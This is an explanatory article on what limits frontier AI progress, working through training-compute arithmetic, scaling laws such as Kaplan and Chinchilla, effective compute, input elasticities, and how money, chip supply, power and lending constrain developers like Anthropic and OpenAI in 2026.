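# Money, Computing Power, Time, Data and Researchers: How the Inputs to Frontier AI Progress Fit Together and Which of Them Limit It

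## The inputs to a frontier model and how they are linked

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. At the end of 2026 they are large language models, which are neural networks that first learn to predict the next piece of a text and are then trained further to follow instructions, solve problems and carry out long tasks. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build them. Each new model takes a lot of money, tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, months of running time, trillions of words of text, and a large research staff.

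People who follow AI usually chart its progress against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The measure is useful because outsiders can estimate it and because capability has risen with it for well over a decade. But training compute itself depends on other inputs, since someone has to pay for the chips and wait while they run. It also doesn't fully determine how good a model is, since the same number of operations produces a much better model now than it did five years ago. So people give different answers when asked what limits AI progress, including money, computing power for experiments, time, data and researchers. Judging between these answers requires working out how the inputs depend on one another.

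### What a developer buys and what it makes

Older lists of inputs have only three entries. *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023), a Time magazine piece, lists compute, data and algorithms. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) lists data, compute and parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a network. Both lists mix things a developer can buy with things it cannot. A developer's own researchers have to find new algorithms, mostly by testing ideas on chips. The number of parameters is a design choice, and more parameters require more compute.

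It is more useful to sort the inputs by where they come from. A developer buys or rents chips, buys or collects data, and hires researchers, using money from investors and from sales of earlier models. No one can buy time, although a developer with more chips can finish the same run in fewer days. The developer makes the other inputs, compute and better software. Compute comes from running chips for some length of time. Better software, meaning better algorithms and better ways of choosing and preparing data, comes from researchers running experiments. The distinction between acquired and made inputs has become less clear lately because AI models now write some of the training data and do part of the research, so data and research labour also come partly from compute.

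Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, draw these dependencies as a graph. An arrow from one quantity to another means that the first helps to produce the second. Their graph has a node for economic output, which can also stand for the revenue of a single AI company. With that reading, and with money written in where it changes hands, the graph goes like this:

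- money → chips, data and researchers' hours
- chips × time → compute, which the developer divides between experiments, training and the running of finished models
- researchers' hours + experimental compute + help from existing AI models → better software
- training compute + software + data → capability
- capability → revenue → money

Software, chips and data accumulate, but chip-hours do not. A year of research adds to the software methods a developer already has, and a bad year doesn't reduce them. Hours when a chip sits idle, however, cannot be used later. Cunningham and colleagues use a separate kind of arrow for accumulation because of this difference.

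The graph also contains loops. A better model brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips. In practice, much of this loop depends on investors' expectations, because investors finance more of the leading companies' spending than customers do. A better model also helps its makers do research on the next one, though the strength of this effect is disputed. The same chips can run experiments, train a model or serve customers, so these uses compete for chip time. The final training run, which produces the released model, uses less than half of the compute for research and development.

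### From money to compute

Two formulas carry most of the arithmetic:

compute (FLOP) = chips × peak speed (FLOP per second) × utilisation × seconds

cost ($) = chips × hours × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It stays well below 100 percent because chips are idle part of the time, until numbers arrive from memory or other chips.

Take a run on 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40 percent utilisation for 100 days. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so:

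10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

The run takes 240 million chip-hours, which cost $480 million at $2 per chip-hour. These are round numbers, not taken from any company's accounts, but the size is realistic. Henshall gives an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023, so the run in this example is about 16 times larger. It is about seven times larger than the biggest run that Our World in Data listed in January 2025.

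The first formula treats chips and days alike. Twice the chips for half the days gives the same compute, and the second formula gives the same bill. What differs is when the model arrives, and how many chips the developer must lay hands on at once. (A run can also be too long for its own good, because methods and chips improve while it is under way.)

Utilisation differs from the other terms in the compute formula because it depends on engineers' work. If they raise it from 40 to 50 percent, the same chips deliver 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP in the same hundred days, a quarter more, which would otherwise have cost another $120 million. So even within the formula, skilled labour can substitute for hardware. The $480 million excludes salaries, data, failed runs and all earlier experiments.

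### From compute to capability: the scaling laws

Researchers use scaling laws to estimate how good a model a given amount of compute can produce. These fitted formulas predict a model's loss from its size and its amount of training data. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one; three English words make about four tokens. Models with lower loss have tended to be more useful, though a lower loss does not guarantee this.

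Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) published the first version of these laws, now superseded, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models since, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. The loss fell along smooth power laws. With plenty of data, each doubling of the parameter count multiplied the loss by about 0.95. They also found that increasing only model size or only data soon brings diminishing returns.

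From the same work comes a formula for compute that is still in daily use. A token passing through a network costs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working back through the network to adjust the parameters costs about four more. With N parameters and D training tokens, then:

C ≈ 6ND

A developer with a fixed budget C therefore has to choose between training a large model on less data and training a small model on more. Kaplan and colleagues strongly favored larger models. In their fit, the best N grows as C^0.73 and the best D only as C^0.27. The field followed them. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

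Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained more than 400 models, of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training data. Three fitting methods gave roughly the same rule, that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The team then tested the rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as many tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent.

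Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the error in the earlier fit on small models and a training schedule of fixed length, which made short runs look worse than they had to. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) found that small models and the way Kaplan's team counted parameters were almost enough to explain the error. The team had left out embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into numbers, which make up a large part of a small network. When Pearce and Song made just these two changes to the Chinchilla law, they recovered an exponent close to Kaplan's 0.73.

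The familiar ratio of 20 tokens per parameter follows from the law by a short calculation. At the best split of a budget, moving a little compute from size to data, or back, no longer lowers the loss. This happens where

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

If α and β are equal, N and D both grow as the square root of C, so the ratio of D to N stays constant. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that, with α and β at about 0.35, B must be about 2.85 times A for that ratio to be 20.

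The constants that the Chinchilla team published did not in fact give 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published chart, and found that those constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, at odds with the model the team had actually built. The fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected fit brings the ratio back to about 20:

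L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

For the worked run, setting D = 20N turns the compute formula into C = 120N², so 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP gives a model of about 1.7 trillion parameters trained on 34 trillion tokens. The Chinchilla paper's projection of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP and 21.2 trillion tokens for a one-trillion-parameter model is in line with this. Doubling the worked run's compute multiplies both parameters and tokens by √2, to about 2.4 trillion parameters and 48 trillion tokens.

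The return on that doubling is modest. With the corrected constants, the worked run ends at a loss of about 1.868, only 0.050 above the floor of 1.817. Spending a second $480 million would reduce that gap to about 0.044, a cut of 12 percent. These figures illustrate the shape of the curve but are not a forecast, because the largest models used in the fit had 16 billion parameters, a hundredth of the size of this run's model.

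### How practice has moved away from the rule

Hardly anyone now trains models at 20 tokens per parameter. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) examined 257 base models whose developers had published both parameter and training-token counts. The median was 1,040 tokens per parameter for ordinary models of 1 to 10 billion parameters and 210 for those of 10 to 100 billion.

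Developers do this on purpose. The Chinchilla rule gives the lowest loss for a training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, and a smaller model is cheaper to run each time a customer sends it a question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives this as the reason for training so far past the ratio. In the worked run, the same $480 million at 210 tokens per parameter trains a model of about 520 billion parameters on 110 trillion tokens. On the corrected Chinchilla constants, its loss is about 0.005 higher than that of the 20-to-1 run, and a run at that ratio could reach the same loss with a bit over half the compute. But each answer costs less than a third as much to produce. A company with hundreds of millions of users will accept the higher loss for that saving, provided it can find 110 trillion tokens.

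Model size also no longer has a single meaning. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so most of its parameters are not used in any given calculation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, almost the same as the worked run. Because only 49 billion parameters are active for each token, 6ND gives about 10^25 FLOP, some 36 times less than the worked run. At that run's speeds and prices, the training would cost about $13 million. This is a rough estimate that ignores part of the computation needed for long texts and everything after pre-training. The model was trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter.

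Post-training, the stage after text prediction, includes reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score. The classic laws have no term for it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, looked for a law covering both stages in a setting small enough to explore thoroughly. They trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, and then by reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. When models were scored on their first attempt at a puzzle, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning grew with the total budget, from 5 to 32 percent for a 20-million-parameter model. When they had 16 attempts, extra pre-training was often the better use of compute. Chess puzzles are very different from a frontier model's work, so the percentages probably don't apply there, though the trend may. If reinforcement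 learning took 30 percent of the compute in the worked run, the 20-to-1 rule would give a model of 1.4 trillion parameters instead of 1.7 trillion.

The best ratio of tokens to parameters is uncertain at this scale. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) tested the Chinchilla law on two large grids of training runs. The law fit well in the middle of the grids but badly at the edges, where models were large or small relative to their data. It adds separate penalties for limited model size and limited data, which implies that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. In these runs, however, increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the law predicts. *Skaling* instead raises the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power, which reduced the average error for the largest held-out runs on one grid from 5.2 to 0.7 percent. When extrapolated to frontier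 budgets, the two laws disagree about the best ratio by as much as a factor of 100. The standard rule gives 1.7 trillion parameters for the worked run, but whether that is the best size is an open question.

### Software progress and effective compute

Scaling laws assume fixed methods, but methods improve. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, defines software progress as the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, through better algorithms or better data. "Software" here therefore includes cleaner training documents as well as better network designs.

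Effective compute combines hardware and software in one measure by multiplying training compute by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. Suppose that a year of research cuts the compute needed for any given result to a third. (Estimates of the true rate vary enormously.) A developer who repeats the run in the worked example a year later, with the same chips, duration of a hundred days and budget, gets a model that would have needed about 10^27 FLOP and cost about $1.4 billion with the old methods. By this measure, the research was worth nearly $1 billion for that run alone.

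The multiplication rests on an assumption: that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. It may not. Cunningham and colleagues judge the simple version,

capability = efficiency × compute

to be wrong as a description of the past, because measured progress has favoured large runs. They set beside it an extreme alternative:

capability = min(efficiency, compute) × compute

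If compute is fixed at 100 in suitable units, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability under either formula. Raising it from 100 to 200 doubles capability under the first formula but does nothing under the second, because there is too little compute to use the better methods. The real relationship presumably lies somewhere between the two, and where it lies determines how much further research can improve models if the supply of chips stops growing.

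### Elasticity, substitutes and the binding constraint

That last question is about how one input depends on another, and economists have exact terms for this. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. In the compute formula, the elasticity of compute with respect to chips is 1, so one percent more chips gives one percent more compute. On the corrected Chinchilla constants, with model size and data growing together, one percent more training compute shrinks the gap between a model's loss and its floor by about 0.18 percent, an elasticity of about −0.18.

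Two inputs are complements if each is of little use without more of the other, and substitutes if one can take the other's place. The elasticity of substitution, σ, puts a number on this. Near 0 the inputs must grow together, like left and right shoes. Above 1 they replace each other well. In the usual textbook formula, output depends on inputs x and y as

output = (½x^ρ + ½y^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

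Suppose that x and y both start at 1 and only x grows. Output then rises by these factors:

| σ | x doubles | x grows tenfold | x grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 266 |

The last three rows are nearly the same in the first column of results but far apart in the last. This makes σ hard to estimate from experience, because modest changes in the mix of inputs have similar effects whether σ is 0.5 or 2. Yet the two values imply very different results for a very large change in one input, such as a sudden abundance of automated researchers. When σ is below 1, there is a limit to how much increasing one input can raise output. With σ at 0.5, no quantity of x can more than double output.

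Within a single training run, there is good evidence that model size and data are complements, meaning that whichever is scarcer limits the result. Huang and colleagues fitted a law in which a free exponent sets how the penalties for a small model and for too little data combine, and they found that the larger penalty dominated.

The binding constraint is the input of which a little more, with the others held fixed, would speed progress most for its cost. It is easy to mistake the largest input for the binding one. Imagine a developer that spends $1 billion a year, with these (invented) elasticities of progress:

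| Input | Spending | Elasticity | Gain in progress from $1 million more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | $800 million | 0.60 | 0.08% |
| Researchers | $150 million | 0.25 | 0.17% |
| Data | $50 million | 0.15 | 0.30% |

Compute accounts for four-fifths of spending and has the highest elasticity, meaning that a one percent increase in compute has a larger effect than a one percent increase in any other input. But one percent more compute costs $8 million, while one percent more data costs $500,000. An extra dollar spent on data has four times the effect of a dollar spent on compute, so data is the binding constraint, even though it is the smallest item in the budget.

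If an extra dollar improved a model more when spent on data than on compute, a sensible developer would move money from compute to data. As data became less scarce, its return would fall, until the last dollar spent on each input brought the same gain. Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's share of spending then equals its elasticity, provided that doubling every input doubles the result. Outsiders could therefore infer elasticities, which can't be observed directly, from any budgets that developers publish. If companies misjudge their own returns, the shares reflect their beliefs rather than the true elasticities. Most budgets are also secret, and almost nothing is known about spending on data and on the AI systems that assist researchers.

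The same reasoning narrows what it can mean to call an input the binding constraint. If a developer could buy every input freely at the going price, no gap like the one in the table would last. A gap lasts only if money can't quickly close it, for example because no one has written the text yet or the manufacturer has already promised the chips to another customer. Money doesn't fit into the table because every row is already in dollars. A developer can balance its spending perfectly and still be short of money. An extra dollar then does the same good wherever the developer spends it, and the developer can move faster only with a larger budget.

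## The view that money is the limit

Money buys, directly or indirectly, every input except time. The leading developers' compute bills triple or quadruple every year, while the cash that the big technology companies earn grows by a little under a quarter a year. Lenders also hesitate to put ever more of their money into one industry. People who think money sets the pace of AI progress therefore expect the bills to exceed the available money sooner or later. In October 2026 some people on Wall Street thought this was starting to happen. *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, described growing "fear and exasperation" among the industry's lenders.

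### How fast the bills grow

Developers rarely publish what a final training run costs, so outsiders have to estimate cost growth from other figures. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows four to five times a year, though there is little data on closed models after early 2025. AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Dividing the growth in compute by 1.3 implies that training costs grow 3.1 to 3.8 times a year. At the lower rate, a successor to the $480 million run in the earlier worked example would cost about $1.5 billion after one year and $14 billion after three.

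Total spending on compute is easier to track. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026.

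At this speed, budgets go out of date within months. Kim (2026) reported in *The great compute crunch* that in April the two companies expected to spend a combined total of nearly $65 billion on training and running models in 2026. Anthropic's bills for the first three quarters were roughly $3 billion, $6 billion and $10 billion. With OpenAI's $50 billion, the total is already about $69 billion, not counting Anthropic's last quarter.

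### Who pays

Revenue from customers covers part of the AI companies' spending. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50 percent more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Wall Street Journal figures relayed by Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, which means it spent about $2.10 for every dollar it earned. Anthropic is much closer to covering its costs. It had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, according to figures from its share prospectus reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It spent almost 60 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute.

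You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, found the loop from better models to revenue to more compute running very fast. The two companies' combined revenue rose from an annual rate of $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. (The sum mixes two kinds of bookkeeping. When a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price and OpenAI only its own cut.)

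For revenue alone to keep up with a compute bill that quadruples every year, it must grow by 41 percent a quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 47 percent in the third, so its growth has little room left to slow. Its compute bill probably grew by something like two-thirds in the third quarter, faster than its revenue. If that continues, investors will have to supply the difference.

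Most of the chips belong to other companies anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly rent, and their largest landlords are among the hyperscalers, the technology giants that run the biggest data centres. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives the hyperscalers' capital spending, with analysts' consensus forecasts from 2027 on:

| Year | Capital spending | Change on the year before |
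|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 | $777 billion | +87% |
| 2027 | about $1.1 trillion | about +40% |
| 2028–2030 | $1.1–1.2 trillion a year | roughly flat |

Until recently these companies could pay for all this from their own earnings. Epoch AI fitted trends to the quarterly filings of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from mid-2023 to early 2026. Capital spending grew by about 70 percent a year, while operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before any investment, grew by about 23 percent. If those trends continue, spending will overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The companies would then need outside financing for 28 percent of their capital spending one year later and 48 percent two years later.

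The trend is a simple extrapolation, and the companies remain profitable because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its working life. But the extrapolation was too optimistic for at least one company. Meta's lines were due to cross in about the third quarter of 2027, yet *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026) reported that the rating agency S&P Global cited negative cash flow when it cut its outlook for Meta's credit in October 2026.

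### Why lenders hold back

Borrowing filled the gap at first. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, Nvidia and SpaceX together raised $17 billion from bonds in 2024, $108 billion in 2025 and $244 billion in 2026 up to about July, according to a Wall Street Journal count cited by 赵 in *AI债务泡沫要破了？* ("Is the AI debt bubble about to burst?").

Then the market tightened. Worldwide issuance of AI-related debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September (Mills, 2026, *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects*). Yields on the safest data-centre bonds rose over the year from below 5 percent to nearly 7 percent (Blakeley, 2026, *The AI boom is running out of credit*). OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion after finding about $11 billion.

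Lenders are cautious partly because they doubt that the revenue will arrive in time. Ma cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of the decade to justify their investments, and will get $3.6 trillion at most. Lenders also limit how much they put into any one industry, however good the borrower. The head of technology lending at a large European bank said in October that the bank was approaching its limit. Credit strategists at Goldman Sachs calculated that the hyperscalers could borrow about $510 billion more if investors let their debts grow to the level of the big American banks. Goldman's equity analysts expect five of the hyperscalers to spend $5.8 trillion on AI between 2025 and 2030. This is probably the most telling comparison for the view that money is the limit, because it doesn't depend on AI failing to earn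 a return.

Higher interest rates, by contrast, matter less than the headlines suggest. Suppose a company buys chips with a loan that it repays in five equal yearly instalments. At 5.75 percent interest, each instalment is 23.6 percent of the purchase price. At 8.5 percent it is 25.4 percent, so the chips cost about 8 percent more. Even at 15 percent, the instalments are only about a quarter higher than at 5.75 percent. Bonds of CoreWeave, which buys AI chips largely with borrowed money and rents them out, yielded more than 15 percent in October. A developer whose compute has been quadrupling every year can absorb a price increase of this size, but would find it harder to cope if lenders refused altogether.

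Some of the people who warn about a capital shortage are also badly placed to judge how widespread it is. The Information called capital, rather than compute, the main bottleneck when it introduced a panel of executives from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda. All three companies are "neoclouds", young firms that rent out AI chips, and lenders tend to stop lending to such firms first.

### The headroom argument

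Suppose lenders stay generous. You's article, from May 2026, gives a reason to expect the recent growth in compute to end anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the world's supply of AI chips, and they can do so only while other users still hold chips for them to take over. The argument goes like this:

1. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equal in power to about 20 million H100s. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as a common yardstick.) Perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were running, depending on how long installation takes. OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million and Anthropic probably of a million or more, which together made 15–20 percent of the compute in operation.
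2. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. The world's stock tripled in 2025.
3. If both developers quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, their combined share grows by a third each year. It doubles in ln 2 / ln(4/3) ≈ 2.4 years. Starting from 20 percent, it reaches 40 percent in about two and a half years and 80 percent within five.
4. After that there is little left to take over, so the two companies' compute can grow only as fast as everyone's. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would have to quadruple the world's stock every year. Better chips would do part of the work, but capital spending would still have to more than double annually.

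You starts from perhaps $1 trillion of capital spending in 2027. Doubling exactly every year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, or roughly 6.5 percent of the world's present output. He thinks growth like this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Analysts evidently don't expect it, since their consensus forecast has spending roughly flat from 2027 to 2030.

The timing is uncertain, as You says, because it depends on the ratio of two growth rates that nobody knows well. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* later estimated, in October 2026, that the computing power of newly sold AI chips was growing by about 2.5 times a year. If the world's total stock of computing power comes to grow at that rate while the two leaders' stock keeps quadrupling each year, their share will double in under 18 months. If their growth slows to tripling each year, the doubling will take nearly four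 years. Other developers also want these chips. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI together may have had almost as much computing power as OpenAI and Anthropic, in which case the two leaders would run out of room to increase their share sooner.

Progress would continue even if spending could grow no further. Flat spending still adds chips to the stock each year, the chips improve, and researchers can go on finding better methods. But capital spending might fail to double either because investors refuse to pay for it or because chip factories and power companies can't fill the orders, so the argument is less clearly about money than it seems.

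### What Anthropic's contracts show

In Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026), Campbell Hutcheson argued that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. He closely studied a single case, the $50 billion programme of American data centres that Anthropic announced in November 2025. Anthropic's revenue was then running below $9 billion a year, and it could not have paid for the programme itself. Investors nevertheless lent nearly $50 billion for it, much of it before Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly in 2026.

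The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. (The industry measures data centres by the power they draw.) The borrower, a company that exists only for this deal, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the chips. If selling them doesn't raise enough, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers the shortfall on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion. Most of this protected debt pays 5.75 percent interest. Other lenders put in $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, at 8.5 percent, and are repaid last.

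The buildings are financed in a similar way. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of data centres. They will lease the space to Fluidstack, which supplies it to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

Hutcheson concludes that a developer doesn't need to have the cash for its own build-out. Lenders will accept its promise of future payments if a supplier with a longer track record takes on part of the risk. The unprotected $4.5 billion suggests that some will lend even when no supplier shares the risk.

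His article came out two months before the October credit squeeze, and the deals he describes depend on the credit of Broadcom and Google. The companies behind the chip deal want to repeat it for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. Epoch AI puts the initial cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts it at up to $50 billion. At those prices, 20 gigawatts would cost $760 billion to $1 trillion, 15 to 20 times what the first deals raised.

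Still, events since August mostly support him on strong borrowers. SpaceX closed $40 billion of debt financing that autumn and Microsoft raised $25 billion. Analysts at Bank of America said capital remained ample for companies with good credit ratings and for projects with a supplier's guarantee. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, the most any company had raised in a stock-market debut. That would cover about two years of compute at its third-quarter rate, but it is only about an eleventh of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure.

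So the squeeze of late 2026 hit weak borrowers much harder than strong ones. Developers are still partly exposed, because some of the companies they rent data centres from are weak borrowers. SB Energy, a data-centre builder controlled by the Japanese investor SoftBank, needs $174 billion of capital to deliver on contracts that are mostly with OpenAI. It has yet to complete a data centre and has put its stock-market listing on hold, according to a Financial Times report cited in *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026).

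### What money cannot buy quickly

Chips are in short supply largely because of two production bottlenecks. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, these were high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins that memory to the processor. Output of the processors themselves was not a bottleneck. Memory's share of the component cost of AI chips also rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent by May 2026.

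Supply does respond to money, sometimes quickly. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom doubled the computing power of the TPUs it shipped, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. That one quarter's shipments exceeded OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. But industry-wide growth of 2.5 times a year is still slower than the fourfold growth the leading developers are used to.

Installing the chips is fast by comparison. In May 2025 CoreWeave said it took about three months from delivery to the first income, and by the end of that year it took only weeks. Constructing a building and supplying it with electricity takes far longer. At Abilene in Texas, OpenAI and its partners planned to complete a 1.2-gigawatt campus in March 2026. Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026) now puts full power as late as mid-2027, over a year behind schedule. The partners also had financing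 to add nearly another gigawatt there, but the expansion fell through. This is good evidence that money is not enough, but it is imperfect because Palladium blames financial as well as operational problems.

Grid connections can take longer still. One planned data centre at Loughton, near London, isn't expected to get grid power until the 2030s, and Microsoft has reportedly withdrawn as its main customer. In the United States, Parekh cites a count of at least 47 large projects hit by delays, withdrawals or blocks in 2026. He also cites an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that only about 35 percent of the planned American pipeline is credible. Money can shorten the wait a little. Anthropic and Fluidstack went to several developers who already had sites with power and permits, so they could build at several sites at once rather than wait for one developer.

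The shortage raises developers' costs by raising the price of a chip-hour. In 2025 OpenAI spent $16 billion on a fleet that grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which is roughly $2 per chip-hour if the fleet grew steadily. Market prices then rose by about 30 percent between the start of 2026 and May. An increase of that size, from $2 to $2.60, raises the cost of the $480 million training run to $624 million.

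A developer can get compute at short notice if it can afford to pay more. Anthropic used $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of its whole compute bill if the two figures count the same things. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the prospectus as saying that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute on multi-year contracts. Money can therefore solve the shortage for one developer, but not for the industry as a whole, at least for a year or two. A higher bid pushes up the price and moves chips from one user to another, but the number of chips stays the same until factories and power companies catch up.

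A developer could avoid the premium by ordering years ahead, but it would have to guess its future revenue. If it orders too much, the payments may ruin it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was referring to this danger in December 2025 when he complained of rivals who "pull the risk dial too far". Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, thought Anthropic would suffer for underestimating the growth in demand, and the short-term bills of the following autumn suggest he was right. So financial risk had limited Anthropic's compute without any lender having to refuse it money.

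Physical delays also make lenders more cautious, because a data centre without power earns no rent. Asthana (2026), in *AI credit boom shifts focus to infrastructure bottlenecks*, found that the risks lenders look for include power shortages and permits. Anthropic can abandon its $45 billion contract with Nscale, another neocloud, if a large project in West Virginia runs late. In August Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips online, out of nearly 500,000 planned.

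## The view that computing power for experiments is the limit

While chips are scarce, a developer has to choose which of its researchers' ideas to test. Some people think this rationing sets the pace of progress. They say the laboratories have more promising ideas than chip-hours to test them, so hiring another researcher only adds to the ideas waiting. Tadepalli (2026) says in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work.

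Researchers compete with customers for chips. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that several frontier developers said in the second half of March 2026 that they might have bought too little compute. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI spent about three-quarters of its compute budget on research and training in 2024, but only about half in 2025. Because its computing power quadrupled in 2025, its researchers still had roughly 2.7 times as much as the year before, but they would have had four times as much if customers hadn't taken a growing share.

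Anthropic apparently protects its researchers from this competition. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the company won't let compute for model development fall below a certain level even if customers suffer, according to a digest of the podcast *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*.

### How a developer tests an idea

Theory rarely settles whether a change to a network or its training data will help, so researchers have to try it. They can't try every idea at full size, so they work upwards. The costs below are fractions of the $480 million run in the earlier worked example:

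1. Researchers train small models with and without the change. A run with a ten-thousandth of the full compute costs about $48,000, so a team can afford many of them.
2. They repeat the comparison at several sizes, fit a scaling law to each version, and extrapolate to see which would win at full size.
3. The ideas that still look good go into a few much larger tests, often called derisking runs. A test at 1 percent of full size costs $4.8 million, and one at 10 percent costs $48 million.
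4. The developer combines the surviving changes in the final training run.

Ted Moskovitz leads the team at Anthropic that studies scaling. In Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, he said this work aims to reduce uncertainty before the company commits compute to its big runs. He also said that controlled experiments are hard to run because so many things change at once. When deciding whether an experiment is justified, his team asks whether the answer would help make Claude, Anthropic's model, smarter, because curiosity alone isn't enough.

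Extrapolation is the weak step. Suppose a new method's efficiency relative to the old one rises by 26 percent with every tenfold increase in compute, and the two are equal at 10^23 FLOP. The new method is then only 0.63 times as efficient as the old one at 10^21 FLOP, but 2.3 times as efficient at 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the scale of the worked run. A team will reject this good method if it tests only at one small size. It can spot the trend by testing at several sizes, provided the trend is smooth and the measurements aren't too noisy.

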